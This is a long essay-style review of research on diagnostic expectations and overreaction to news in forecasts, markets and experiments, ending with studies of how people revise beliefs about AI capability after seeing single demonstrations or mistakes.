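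The result for **overconfidence** is less decisive. Overconfidence can explain why individuals overreact while their average underreacts, and Broer and Kohlhas have used it to explain forecasts of GDP and inflation. But an overconfident forecaster can at most treat her own evidence as perfect. The average forecast then moves only as far as the truth, so overconfidence can't explain an average that overreacts, as it does for company earnings growth. Among the 22 macroeconomic series, only federal government spending is a reasonably clear case of this, and the result just misses significance at the 5% level. A better test would measure forecasters' reactions to public and private news separately.

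Incentives could distort reported forecasts. A forecaster who wants to stand out may exaggerate her own evidence, which would look like overreaction. However, the Survey of Professional Forecasters is anonymous, and it shows overreaction as clearly as Blue Chip, which names its participants. This isn't conclusive, because forecasters might send the anonymous survey the same numbers they give their clients. Forecasters who wanted to stay close to the average forecast, or to avoid large revisions, would underreact instead. If forecasters were more averse to being too high than too low, their errors wouldn't average zero, but for most variables the average error is close to zero.

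Rational learning is the hardest rival explanation to rule out. Interest rates fell for most of the period the surveys cover, and the average forecast was too high by about 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points. Forecasters who were slow to recognise a long decline would make this error. Diagnostic expectations can't explain it, because the model predicts errors that average zero.

For company earnings, the evidence against rational learning is stronger. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues report in *Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns* (2017), the working-paper version of the stock-analyst study, that their tests favour diagnostic expectations over both rational learning and adaptive expectations. A newer study by Bianchi, Lee, Ludvigson and Ma addresses the objection that errors look predictable only in hindsight. As NBER's *Are There Predictable Errors in Investor Expectations?* (2026) explains,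 they trained a machine-learning model on data from 1970 to 2005 and had it make forecasts up to 2023, using only information that investors could have had at the time. Its forecasts of earnings growth were 63% more accurate than the median analyst's, and survey respondents showed little sign of learning from their past errors.

That result is evidence against rational learning, but it gives little support to diagnostic expectations. The analysts in the study nearly always overestimated earnings growth, and their forecasts barely changed when a recession was coming. Under diagnostic expectations, they would instead have exaggerated the latest news.

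### Over-extrapolation after an oil shock

Cai (2025), in *Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle*, revives a form of extrapolation that the earlier tests seemed to reject. Cai used OPEC announcements that moved oil prices to examine how average Blue Chip forecasts responded to news about oil supply. The main comparison covered household income, consumer prices and the federal funds rate.

Cai first looked at total output, which fell slowly after a shock that raised oil prices by 10% and reached its low point nearly three years later. At first, forecasters expected output to be 0.1% lower in a year's time, but it turned out 0.3% lower. After about three years the error reversed, and they expected output to stay lower than it did. They overreacted from the start when forecasting consumer prices.

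Both patterns appear if forecasters follow a simple rule and expect the effect they see today to stay the same. When the effect builds up slowly, they underestimate it at first and overestimate it once it starts to fade. When the effect is largest at the beginning, they overestimate it throughout. This rule matched the forecasts better than the version of diagnostic expectations in which each forecaster has noisy private information. Cai took θ and the amount of noise from the 2020 survey study, and with that much noise the model's average forecast never overreacted, even for consumer prices.

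Different values of θ and the noise would help with consumer prices but not with output. In Cai's equations, the average forecast overreacts only if

θ > noise + number of quarters since the shock

where "noise" is a positive number that is larger when forecasters' information is worse. With θ = 0.5, this can be true only in the quarter of the shock itself. The model can therefore produce early overreaction, but not forecasts that start out sluggish and overshoot years later.

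This failure depends on the period forecasters use for comparison. In Cai's version, it is the previous quarter. If forecasters instead kept comparing the present with the outlook before the shock, the exaggeration would last while their information improved, and the average forecast could overshoot later. Explaining the output forecasts would require them to look back more than three years. That is much longer than the single quarter assumed in the 2020 survey study, but close to the three years or so that Bordalo and colleagues estimated for stocks.

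Cai's test covers only one kind of shock and only average forecasts, so it doesn't overturn the evidence on individuals. The simple rule also can't be literally true of them. Someone who expected today's value to last would revise her forecasts for all future dates by the same amount in every series, but in the surveys, revisions depend on persistence. In Cai's own explanation, which is closer to rational learning, people can't tell temporary shocks from lasting ones, and they have too simple a picture of how their own spending feeds back into the economy. They therefore mistake the feedback for a larger shock. Over-extrapolation better fits average forecasts after an oil shock, while diagnostic expectations better fits individual revisions and series that reverse.

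### Can macroeconomic data reveal θ?

Economists also estimate θ from the behaviour of the economy, by building diagnostic expectations into a macroeconomic model. But a rational model with other features, such as slow-moving wages, might produce exactly the same behaviour, in which case no amount of data could show whether θ was zero.

Guo (2026), in *On the Identification of Diagnostic Expectations*, used two models from L'Huillier and colleagues to test whether diagnostic expectations can be distinguished from rational ones. Guo fitted the smaller model to American output growth, inflation and interest rates from 1982 to 1997, and estimated θ, which measures the strength of diagnostic expectations, at 0.57. Guo then set θ to zero, which makes expectations rational, and adjusted all the other parameters to match the diagnostic model as closely as possible, but no combination reproduced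 it. With 80 quarters of data, a standard statistical test would distinguish the two models about 95% of the time.

After a rise in government spending, output and inflation in the diagnostic model keep rising for a quarter before they start to fall. In the closest rational model, the effects shrink from the start. People in the diagnostic model overestimate future inflation, so borrowing seems cheap at first, then expensive as the overestimate shrinks and the central bank raises interest rates.

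The larger model was a harder test because its many frictions provide more ways for a rational version to match the diagnostic one. The estimate of θ was 0.72, and again no rational version matched. After an unexpected rise in interest rates, for example, the closest rational version could match either the size of the fall in output or its duration, but not both. Slow-moving wages were the most important friction in producing the diagnostic model's behaviour, because they give exaggerated beliefs more time to affect prices and spending, but they didn't replace θ.

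It is harder to measure the size of θ than to distinguish it from zero. In the smaller model, a version with θ = 0.81 behaves so much like the one with θ = 0.57 that 80 quarters of data would distinguish them only about 15% of the time. The 0.81 version also requires some implausible values for other parameters, such as people caring far too little about the next quarter, so outside evidence could help rule it out. In the larger model, the size of investment shocks is the hardest to determine from the data, and the estimate of θ hardly changes between versions that are hard to tell apart.

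Guo assumes the diagnostic model is true and tests whether a rational model could imitate it. The result shows that a positive θ would have a detectable effect on the economic data, but not that such an effect must come from diagnostic expectations. Over-extrapolation, or the learning problem Cai describes, might produce a very similar effect. Guo compared the diagnostic model only with rational expectations, but the same method could be used with either of these rivals.

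## Whether striking news produces more overreaction than ordinary news

A single θ for all news implies that people exaggerate a dramatic announcement and a routine one in the same proportion. Several groups of researchers have tested whether they do. Their answers seem to conflict, partly because "striking" can mean at least four things:

- A *large surprise* is a result far from what people expected, such as earnings well above analysts' forecasts.
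- *Strong evidence* has a likelihood ratio far from one, so it should change people's minds a lot.
- *Vivid* news is easy to picture or hard to ignore, perhaps because it comes as a story or gets heavy coverage.
- News from an *extreme category* is of a kind, such as mergers, in which a few past cases had enormous consequences.

News can have one of these properties without the others. A company might report earnings so far above forecasts that investors doubt the number reflects its value, so the report is a huge surprise but weak evidence. A positive result from a very reliable test is strong evidence but no surprise if the doctor was already 90% sure of the diagnosis. A chief executive's resignation belongs to an extreme category even if it changes nothing at the company.

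The basic formula for diagnostic forecasts exaggerates large and small surprises in the same proportion. With θ = 0.5, news that should raise a forecast by 1 point raises it by 1.5, and news that should raise it by 10 points raises it by 15. The error is ten times as large in the second case, but the error-on-revision slope is the same. For yes-or-no questions, the same is true of strong and weak evidence on the log-odds scale. Vividness doesn't appear in the formula, so it could matter only by changing θ or the comparison case.

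The category doesn't matter either, as long as the rational forecast is right. This is because the basic formula assumes that news shifts the bell curve of possible outcomes without changing its width. Without this assumption, the same weighting rule makes the category very important.

### Categories with extreme outliers

Kwon and Tang (2025), in *Extreme Categories and Overreaction to News*, assume that people judge a news item by recalling similar events, and that outliers come to mind most easily. An investor who reads about a product launch is more likely to think of the first iPhone than of a typical launch.

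Kwon and Tang replace the bell curve with a power law, under which very large outcomes are rare but much more common than a bell curve would allow. A power law has an exponent that measures how quickly the probability falls as outcomes get larger. With an exponent of 2, for example, an effect twice as large is a quarter as likely. A lower exponent means a fatter tail, and Kwon and Tang measure a category's extremeness as one divided by its exponent. They use days without an announcement as the comparison case. The weighting rule then gives

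believed exponent = true exponent + θ × (true exponent − exponent on days without news)

Days without news have an extremeness of 0.35 (an exponent of 2.86). Suppose a category of news has an extremeness of 0.5 (an exponent of 2). With θ = 0.5, investors act as if the exponent were 1.57, so they believe the tail is fatter than it is. In the model, an investor's own information sets a minimum for the news's effect on the company. The average effect is 1.5 times that minimum, but investors expect it to be 1.64 times. The share price therefore moves 9% too far, and about 8% of the move later reverses.

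For a category with an extremeness of 0.3, the same calculation gives slight underreaction, because extreme outcomes are rarer there than on days without news and investors exaggerate that rarity. So a positive θ can produce underreaction, which it can't do in the basic formula unless the comparison case is unusual. Within a category, however, investors exaggerate large and small news in the same proportion. They exaggerate a trivial merger by the same 9% as a transformative one, because the proportion depends only on the category.

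To test this, Kwon and Tang collected announcements by large American companies from 2011 to 2018 and sorted them into 24 categories. They estimated each category's extremeness from the largest 10% of share-price moves on announcement days. The estimates ranged from 0.30 to 0.56, and 18 categories were more extreme than days without news. Leadership changes, mergers and lawsuits were among the more extreme. Earnings announcements often move prices a lot, but they were among the least extreme because the best ones don't move prices much more than other good ones.

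In the most extreme categories, about 24% of the announcement-day return reversed over the next 90 trading days (95% confidence interval: 7% to 42%). In the least extreme, prices drifted a further 6% in the same direction, though this estimate is compatible with no drift. Across the 24 categories, the correlation between extremeness and later returns was −0.65. Trading also fitted the model. When a share price moved by 10%, investors traded 5.0% of the company's shares that day in the least extreme category and 6.7% in the most extreme.

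By the model's formula, a θ of 0.5 would produce a reversal of about 13% in the most extreme category, and a reversal of 24% would require a θ of about 0.8. The confidence interval includes both. Overreaction on announcement days could itself make a category look extreme, which would make the reasoning circular. But the results were similar when Kwon and Tang measured extremeness from later earnings growth, or only from announcements in the previous five years.

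The evidence has some gaps. The effect was clear for good news but smaller and not statistically significant for bad news. Announcements about clients were among the less extreme categories, yet their returns reversed. Since the main results concern prices, they depend on how quickly better-informed investors step in. Evidence from analysts' forecasts also supports the effect, but Kwon and Tang describe it only as suggestive.

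### Weak and strong evidence

Stronger evidence, by contrast, seems to produce less overreaction. Augenblick and colleagues argue that people usually know which way news should move their beliefs but not how far. Because people know their estimate of its strength is rough, they pull it towards a middling value, which makes weak evidence seem stronger than it is and strong evidence seem weaker.

In their main experiment, 500 people saw a card from one of two decks and estimated the probability that it came from each. Both decks were equally likely. One had more spades and the other more diamonds, and participants knew the numbers. Augenblick and colleagues used 16 strengths of evidence, from a nearly worthless card to one with a likelihood ratio of about 20. The average response followed the curve

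perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

where strength is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. For someone who starts at 50%, this curve and the basic formula give very different answers:

| Likelihood ratio | Correct probability | Curve fitted to the experiment | Basic formula with θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 52.4% | 53.7% | 53.6% |
| 1.8 | 64% | 64% | 71% |
| 3 | 75% | 72% | 84% |
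| 20 | 95% | 88% | 99% |

The two agree when evidence is very weak. In an earlier version of the paper, Augenblick and colleagues estimated that overreaction turns into underreaction at a correct probability of 64%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. Previous experiments of this kind had almost always used stronger evidence, which explains why they found underreaction. When participants could buy evidence, they bought too many weak signals and too few strong ones.

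The pattern held when the two decks weren't equally likely, and it was stronger among people who felt less certain of their answers. It also appeared in a more natural setting, where 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning as an imaginary game went on. A basket in the fourth quarter predicts the result much better than one in the first. The fans overreacted to early baskets and underreacted to late ones, switching in the third quarter.

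Augenblick and colleagues studied markets with real money at stake, using about 260,000 sporting events on a betting market and some 20 years of options on the S&P 500 share index. They applied the test that compares the movement of a probability with the fall in uncertainty. Long before the outcome, prices moved more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Near the end they moved less than it justified, and for the options this change came about two weeks before expiry. The researchers could not observe how strong each piece of news was, so they assumed that news is weak when the outcome is far off and strong when it is close. Other things also change as an outcome approaches, so this evidence is weaker than the experiments, but it is reassuring that the results agree.

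*Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* (Bastianello and Imas, 2026) finds that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence when they pay too little attention to one feature of a problem. If they neglect several features at once, they can overreact to both.

### Many possibilities and limited attention

With two decks there are only two possible answers, but most news leaves many. Ba and colleagues propose that people then form beliefs in two steps. First, their attention goes to the possibilities that are most representative of the news, and they give these too much weight, exactly as in the weighting rule with θ. Then they process the result imprecisely, which pulls their answer towards giving every possibility the same probability:

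final belief = λ × belief after the first step + (1 − λ) × equal share

If λ is 1, there is no imprecision. Ba and colleagues tested the model on 3,856 people, who knew how many red and blue balls each of several bags contained. They saw one ball from a bag chosen at random and estimated the probability that each bag was the one chosen. The best-fitting values were θ = 0.85 and λ = 0.70.

Suppose a red ball is drawn from one of two bags, which contain 90% and 10% red balls. The correct probability that it came from the redder bag is 90%. The first step raises this to 98% and the second lowers it to 84%, so the person underreacts. With five bags containing 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% red balls, the correct probability of the reddest bag is 36%. The first step raises this to 47% and the second lowers it to 39%, so she now overreacts, because the first step had more probability to take from the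 bags in between. She also overestimates the probability of the least red bag, at about 7% instead of 4%. Neither step alone could make her overestimate both bags, but participants did overestimate both.

With three or more bags, participants' overreaction grew with the number of bags and was greatest with eleven. It was weaker when the evidence was stronger, as Augenblick and colleagues would expect. In the more complex settings, the two-step model captured 92% of the predictable variation in people's beliefs, compared with 36% for imprecision alone. But the model's average parameter values imply slight overreaction with two bags when the evidence is fairly weak, whereas participants underreacted in nearly all the ordinary two-bag conditions.

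These experiments also separate how surprising news is from how strong it is as evidence. Suppose a ball is drawn from one of two bags, one 60% red and the other 60% blue, and there is a 70% chance that it's the mostly red bag. A blue ball should lower that chance to 61%, but the model gives 52%. A red ball should raise it to 78%, but the model gives only 73%. The two balls are equally strong evidence, but the model predicts that people will overreact to the surprising blue ball and underreact to the expected red one. Participants did overreact to surprising balls when the evidence was fairly weak, but they underreacted when it was strong. After an expected ball, nearly 30% of answers moved in the wrong direction.

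Part of this reaction to surprise comes from the second step, which pulls every answer towards 50%, rather than from the news. A surprising ball also moves the correct answer towards 50%, so someone who merely paid too little attention to the starting odds would appear to overreact to surprises.

### Vivid news

Attention might also explain why vivid news affects people more, but there is little direct evidence for this. In *Fooling Yourself* (2026), participants saw evidence either about an urn or within a story. Among those whose answers were closest to Bayes' rule, the estimated strength of reaction was 2.1 times the correct one with the urn and 3.3 times with the story. In another version of the story it was 1.7 times, not clearly different from the urn result. Among participants who seemed to follow a different rule, it was about 2.1 times in all three versions. So a story can strengthen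 the reaction, but it doesn't always. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers sorted people by their answers, so different kinds of people may have ended up in each group.

Drawing attention to something doesn't necessarily make people overreact. In one of their five-bag experiments, Ba and colleagues directed participants' attention to a bag that was effectively random. Participants gave that bag too much weight and, on average, underreacted to the ball. Visual prominence also affected attention much less than representativeness did. A vivid detail may therefore lead people to overweight whichever outcome it brings to mind, whether or not the news made that outcome more likely.

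Stock market data don't support a simple rule either. *The Inefficient Pricing of News* reports that investors underreacted to news with a negative tone and to news about quantities. Bad news is often vivid, so if vividness alone caused overreaction, we would expect investors to overreact to negative news.

### News that settles the question

In the smooth version of the model, people exaggerate news less when it leaves less doubt. Bianchi and colleagues derive how much less from R, the variance that remains after the news divided by the variance before it:

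effective θ = θR / (1 + θ(1 − R))

With θ = 0.5, the effective θ is 0.43 for news that removes a tenth of the variance, 0.20 for news that removes half, and 0.03 for news that removes nine tenths. If decisive news of this last kind should raise a forecast by 2 points, the forecast would rise by 2.07 points with the effective θ, compared with 3 in the basic formula.

News can also make the future more uncertain. If it raises the variance by 30%, the effective θ is 0.76, so people overreact more than in the basic formula and become too unsure of their forecasts. As in Kwon and Tang's result, people exaggerate an increase in the chance of extreme outcomes. But the size of the surprise makes no difference by itself. If a statistic is equally reliable whatever it shows, a shocking figure and a dull one leave the same uncertainty, so people exaggerate both in the same proportion.

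Bianchi and colleagues present their model as consistent with the finding that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. On its own, the model explains only the overreaction, because the effective θ can fall to zero but not below it. To explain the underreaction, they also have to assume that people perceive the evidence with some noise. The noise weakens every reaction, and when the evidence is strong, little exaggeration is left to offset it.

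### Surprises too large to take at face value

In *Huge If True*, Graeber, Roth and colleagues (2026) study surprises whose meaning is uncertain. When a company's earnings beat forecasts, investors have to decide how much each extra dollar of earnings adds to the company's value, which Graeber and colleagues call the multiplier. The multiplier depends on things that are hard to judge, such as whether the higher earnings will last. If the surprise is enormous, a large multiplier would imply an implausible jump in the share price, so investors conclude that the multiplier is probably small.

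Suppose investors think the multiplier is around 10 but are very unsure, and that share-price reactions have a standard deviation of 5%. With one plausible choice for the amount of uncertainty, the formula in *Huge If True* gives these rational responses:

| Earnings surprise, as a share of the stock price | Response if the multiplier is certainly 10 | Response if it is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 1.1% |
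| 1% | 10% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 100% | 8.0% |

Investors who are unsure respond slightly more to the small surprise and far less to the largest one. If they were completely unsure, they would react only to whether the company beat or missed the forecasts.

To test this, Graeber and colleagues asked 896 Americans with trading accounts to predict how the share prices of real companies would react to upcoming earnings reports. The researchers chose the earnings figures at random. About half the participants had to read irrelevant background material and answer within 40 seconds, which made it harder to work out what the figures meant. This made their predictions about a quarter less sensitive to the size of the surprise overall, but about a quarter more sensitive to small surprises.

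They then examined nearly 250,000 earnings announcements by American companies from 1984 to 2023. When a surprise was larger by 0.1% of the share price, the return was 0.197 percentage points higher on average. For companies one standard deviation harder to value, this response was 0.088 points stronger among small surprises and 0.013 points weaker among large ones. Distractions such as a Friday announcement, by contrast, weakened the response to small surprises too.

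If investors were overreacting to small surprises and underreacting to large ones, prices should later have reversed after small surprises and drifted further after large ones. Graeber and colleagues found no sign that this happened more at companies that were hard to value. They therefore suggest that investors may be reasoning soundly, and that discounting a huge surprise need not be a mistake. The evidence for this is reasonable but indirect. Share prices did drift after earnings announcements in general, so the market wasn't fully rational, and the experiment included no surprise larger than 1% of the share price. Participants under time pressure also gave different answers from the others despite having the same relevant information, so at least one set of answers wasn't the best use of that information, though the rushed answers may have been sensible for people in a hurry.

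Doubt about the evidence is a poor explanation for overreaction. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) proves that people who suspect the evidence is uninformative can underreact to surprises in every situation, but that no doubt of the kind it considers can make them overreact in every situation.

### Which of these accounts really conflict

The table compares the predictions for three kinds of news.

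| Account | Weak signal | Decisive signal | Signal from an extreme category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic formula, fixed θ | Overreaction | Overreaction in the same proportion, until no doubt remains | Nothing special |
| Kwon and Tang | Depends on the category | Depends on the category | Overreaction, in the same proportion for large and small news |
| Augenblick and colleagues | Overreaction | Underreaction | No direct prediction |
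| Ba and colleagues | Overreaction, especially with many possibilities | Less overreaction, or underreaction | No direct prediction |
| Smooth version (Bianchi and colleagues) | Overreaction | Almost none | More overreaction if the news increases uncertainty |
| Graeber and colleagues | Strong response to a small surprise, possibly sound | No direct prediction, but a huge surprise of unclear meaning gets discounted, possibly soundly | No direct prediction |

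The basic formula conflicts with the card experiment. Both concern evidence of known strength, but when that evidence is strong, the formula predicts the opposite error from the one the experiment found. The experiment is good evidence against a fixed θ for simple yes-or-no questions. The smooth version reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it.

Kwon and Tang's account mostly doesn't conflict with that of Augenblick and colleagues, because the first concerns the shape of a category's tail and the second concerns the strength of a particular item of news. Both are compatible with overreaction to a vague merger rumour, which is weak evidence from an extreme category. They disagree about strong evidence from an extreme category, such as detailed and reliable news of a merger. Kwon and Tang would expect the same proportional overreaction as for the rumour, while Augenblick and colleagues would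 expect less overreaction, or underreaction.

In Kwon and Tang's data, large announcement-day returns after good news reversed proportionally more than small ones. Their model predicts no such difference, and the other account predicts the opposite if large returns reflect strong evidence. The result doesn't settle the question, since some returns may have been large only because investors overreacted. A proper test would need a measure of the strength of news that doesn't come from the announcement-day price.

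The two accounts also differ on why share prices drift after earnings announcements. Kwon and Tang attribute the drift to the lack of extreme outliers among such announcements, while Augenblick and colleagues suggest that earnings are strong evidence about a company's near future. Both could be right. Augenblick and colleagues also mention a way to combine the accounts, in which the outliers people remember help to set the moderate strength they assume news has by default. People would then overreact to more of the news in categories with extreme outliers, but still underreact to the very strongest news. This seems plausible to me, but it would need its own test.

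*Huge If True* is consistent with both the card experiment and the basic formula. Participants in the experiment knew what was in each deck, so they had enough information to work out the right answer. Investors don't know the multiplier, and a muted response to a huge number may be correct. In the formula, θ multiplies the change in the rational forecast, not the gap between a reported number and what people expected. If a huge earnings figure should barely change the forecast, the formula predicts little overreaction.

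Some of the remaining disagreement may arise because researchers ask people different questions. Fan, Liang and Peng (2022), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, gave people the same signals and asked them either to infer the underlying state or to forecast a future outcome. People underreacted when they made inferences and overreacted when they made forecasts. The card and bag experiments mostly test inferences, whereas share prices and economic surveys depend on forecasts. People who underreact to a decisive card therefore might not underreact to equally decisive news when forecasting.

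## What people infer from a single AI demonstration

A capability demonstration is a publicly shown AI result, such as a benchmark score, a proof or a product release, from which people infer what AI can or soon will do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows a distinction from cognitive science between *competence*, an underlying ability, and *performance*, how that ability shows on a particular occasion. A single demonstration is limited evidence of competence because a system can pass one test without having the ability, or fail it because of the question's wording. The diagnostic expectations model implies that viewers will usually change their beliefs too much in response to one performance.

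### One viewer and three arrival times

Suppose she watches a video of a robot cleaning a kitchen it has never seen before, and wonders when shops will sell a robot that can do most household chores. Robots are still poor at this. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) quotes a success rate of only 12% on real household tasks, even as AI agents' scores on software benchmarks soar. The probabilities here are invented. With θ = 0.5, the weighting rule turns the rational belief into the one in the last column:

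| Arrival | Before the video | Rational belief after it | Ratio | Rational belief × root of ratio | What she believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 2 years | 5% | 10% | 2 | 0.141 | 14% |
| 2 to 10 years | 35% | 45% | 1.29 | 0.510 | 49% |
| Later | 60% | 45% | 0.75 | 0.390 | 37% |

The video should raise the chance of such a robot within ten years from 40% to 55%, but she puts it at 63%. She is right that the video is good news, and she still thinks 2 to 10 years is the most likely range. If no more news arrives, her estimate falls back to 55% the next month.

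This calculation compares the new outlook with last month's. The video might bring something else to mind:

| Comparison case | Its probabilities, in the same order | What she believes |
|---|---|---|
| Last month's expectations | 5%, 35%, 60% | 14%, 49%, 37% |
| The outlook when she last saw an older robot | 2%, 20%, 78% | 18%, 54%, 28% |
| A person who has just learned to clean a kitchen | 90%, 8%, 2% | 1%, 33%, 66% |

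In the last row, the probabilities describe how soon the person will manage the other chores. Almost anyone who can clean a kitchen can soon do the laundry too, so the robot stands out for how long it may take. The viewer becomes more sceptical than she was before the video. The presenter may partly influence which comparison she makes. For example, a company that first plays a clip of last year's robot falling over invites comparison with older robots.

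### Judging AI by what people find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people expect AI to struggle with the same problems that people do. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests and measured each one's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. They then gave the problems to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5, whose scores are now only of historical interest. It solved 82%, compared with 67% for the average person, and was about as likely to fail an easy problem as a hard one.

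The 911 participants who predicted ChatGPT's answers put its chance of success at about 90% on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, which was too optimistic for the easy problems and too pessimistic for the hard ones. Their predictions were similar to those that the most optimistic participants in another group made about a human. They seem to have pictured ChatGPT as a person who is very good at mathematics.

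About 800 participants also saw ChatGPT get one problem right or wrong, then revised their prediction of its performance on a different, hard problem. Dreyfuss and Raux estimate that a success on a typical hard problem raised this prediction by about 13 percentage points more than a success on an easy one. A failure on an easy problem lowered it by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. People made the same distinctions when judging a human, where they make sense because only a strong student solves the hardest problems and only a weak one fails the easiest.

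In Dreyfuss and Raux's model of *human projection*, people judge how hard a task is for AI by taking a weighted average of its true difficulty for AI and its difficulty for humans. The weight on human difficulty measures how much they project. People may rely on what they know about other people because AI is hard to predict.

Projection can persist despite a lot of feedback. In another experiment, 117 participants delegated 60 problems, one at a time, to either a human or an AI, and saw whether each answer was right. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems. When Dreyfuss and Raux presented the AI as a human-like assistant called Morgan, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for both easy and hard problems. When they called the same AI a "black box", only 15% did. In an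 earlier, larger sample, this overuse was also less common with the black box, but the share of participants who chose the best policy was no higher.

### Mistakes that no person would make

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website that picks its responses from a stock of vetted answers. The answers are sound, but Dewey sometimes picks one that answers a different question. Asked which brand of car seat to buy, it might explain where to install a car seat or recommend a brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily have made the first mistake.

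The researchers showed five real conversations with the chatbot Dewey to 905 people who had or were expecting children. Everyone saw the same three useful answers, followed by two useless ones. The researchers randomly chose whether each person's useless answers were mistakes that a reasonable person might make or stranger ones, which other parents had rated as equally useless. The strange mistakes reduced participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the reasonable ones did, and their trust by 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of those who had seen strange mistakes asked for a link to the chatbot instead of one to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) used it. Because these numbers are so small, the effect on use is much less certain than the effect on beliefs.

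Dreyfuss and Raux argue that these reactions were too strong, because Dewey is accurate most of the time and its strange mistakes are a poorer guide to its ability than they would be to a person's. But participants had seen only five conversations, and among chatbots in general, a bizarre mistake might well be a worse sign than an understandable one. The experiment is good evidence that people react to how human a mistake looks, but weaker evidence that they are wrong to do so.

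### From one answer to another question

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied a much wider range of questions. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then learned whether it had answered a different question correctly, and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such responses, using questions from 79 tasks in two benchmarks that cover subjects such as law, chemistry and logic.

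For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants didn't change their estimate. Seeing a right answer about a television comedy, for example, didn't change how well they expected the AI to do at arithmetic. The researchers therefore used an algorithm to look for pairs that did change people's minds, and trained a statistical model on the responses. The model predicted a change of belief 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. This asymmetry may not be a bias, because if people already expect an AI to succeed, a wrong answer is more surprising and may also be stronger evidence.

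Vafa and colleagues then used their statistical model to estimate how well people's expectations would match the performance of eight language models of the time. Of the eight, GPT-4 matched expectations best for users willing to rely on an AI whenever success seemed more likely than not, but worst for users who demanded 99% confidence, because its good answers made people too sure about its other answers. The differences at the 99% level were small, with GPT-4 scoring 0.379 and the best model 0.392 on a scale from zero to one.

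In a smaller test with 585 pairs of questions, participants knew that some answers came from people and others from AI, but not which. Their predictions were still more accurate for people, probably because human successes and failures followed a more familiar pattern.

People may also expect AI to be more uniform than it is. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, asked 203 people to take trivia quizzes and estimate how another person or an AI had done. Without feedback, participants expected the AI to beat their own score by 3 questions out of 12, and another person to beat it by only 0.8. They also expected the AI's ability to vary less between topics than a person's. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly warns that strong benchmark results lead people to wrongly expect the same gains on untested tasks.

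### Newer evidence

Studies from 2026 have mixed results. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected to confirm that mistakes on easy tasks put people off more than mistakes on hard ones. They showed 577 Americans an AI tool's ten attempts to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, always on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them 50 cents if it succeeded.

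More failures led to lower bids, but the type of failure hardly affected them. The average bid was 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers chose a sample size to detect a difference of about 5 cents, so they could have missed a smaller one. Participants' ratings of how useful AI would be to them did depend on the type of failure, in the expected direction. Participants had also seen ten results and a summary of them, so they may have learned where the tool failed and had less need to guess from how hard the diagrams were for humans. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept strange mistakes if they can easily see the pattern.

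In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) found projection in decisions with no right answer, such as how much risk to take. Participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose, and individuals tended to predict that GPT-4o would choose as they did. Experience with AI didn't noticeably reduce this tendency.

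*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment in which people underreacted to evidence about an AI's accuracy. The 240 participants used a simulated AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 trials, they learned whether the AI had been right and estimated its future accuracy. Their estimates moved about half as far as Bayes' rule required, which corresponds to a θ of about −0.5. They also carried beliefs from one kind of task to the next. Someone who finished a task 10 points more confident in the AI started the next one 3 to 4 points more confident.

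In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalyzed the same data and found that 67% of the estimates hadn't changed. The rest moved about 95% as far as Bayes' rule required. The average of one half therefore doesn't describe a typical reaction. This doesn't prove that some participants were nearly rational, because the researchers selected the estimates that moved, and participants can change their minds slightly without changing their estimates. The experiment also doesn't show how people react to a striking public demonstration, which is very different from a routine success in a series of ten.

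### Projection is a different mistake

Projection and diagnostic expectations can both make someone overreact to a demonstration. A person who projects is wrong about which abilities go together in AI, while a diagnostic forecaster is right about this but exaggerates what the demonstration implies.

Suppose an AI is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong AI solves 90% of problems and a weak one solves 70%, regardless of how hard people find them. Someone who projects thinks a strong AI solves 98% of easy problems and 70% of hard ones, while a weak AI solves 90% of easy problems and 20% of hard ones. The table shows the probability each viewer assigns to the AI being strong after seeing one result.

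| Result | Correct belief | Diagnostic, θ = 0.5 | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a hard problem | 56% | 59% | 78% |
| Success on an easy problem | 56% | 59% | 52% |
| Failure on a hard problem | 25% | 16% | 27% |
| Failure on an easy problem | 25% | 16% | 17% |

After an AI fails an easy problem, the two biased viewers reach almost the same conclusion. But the projecting viewer takes the problem's difficulty into account, while the diagnostic viewer correctly ignores it. Dreyfuss and Raux found that difficulty affected what people inferred, as projection predicts and the diagnostic rule alone does not.

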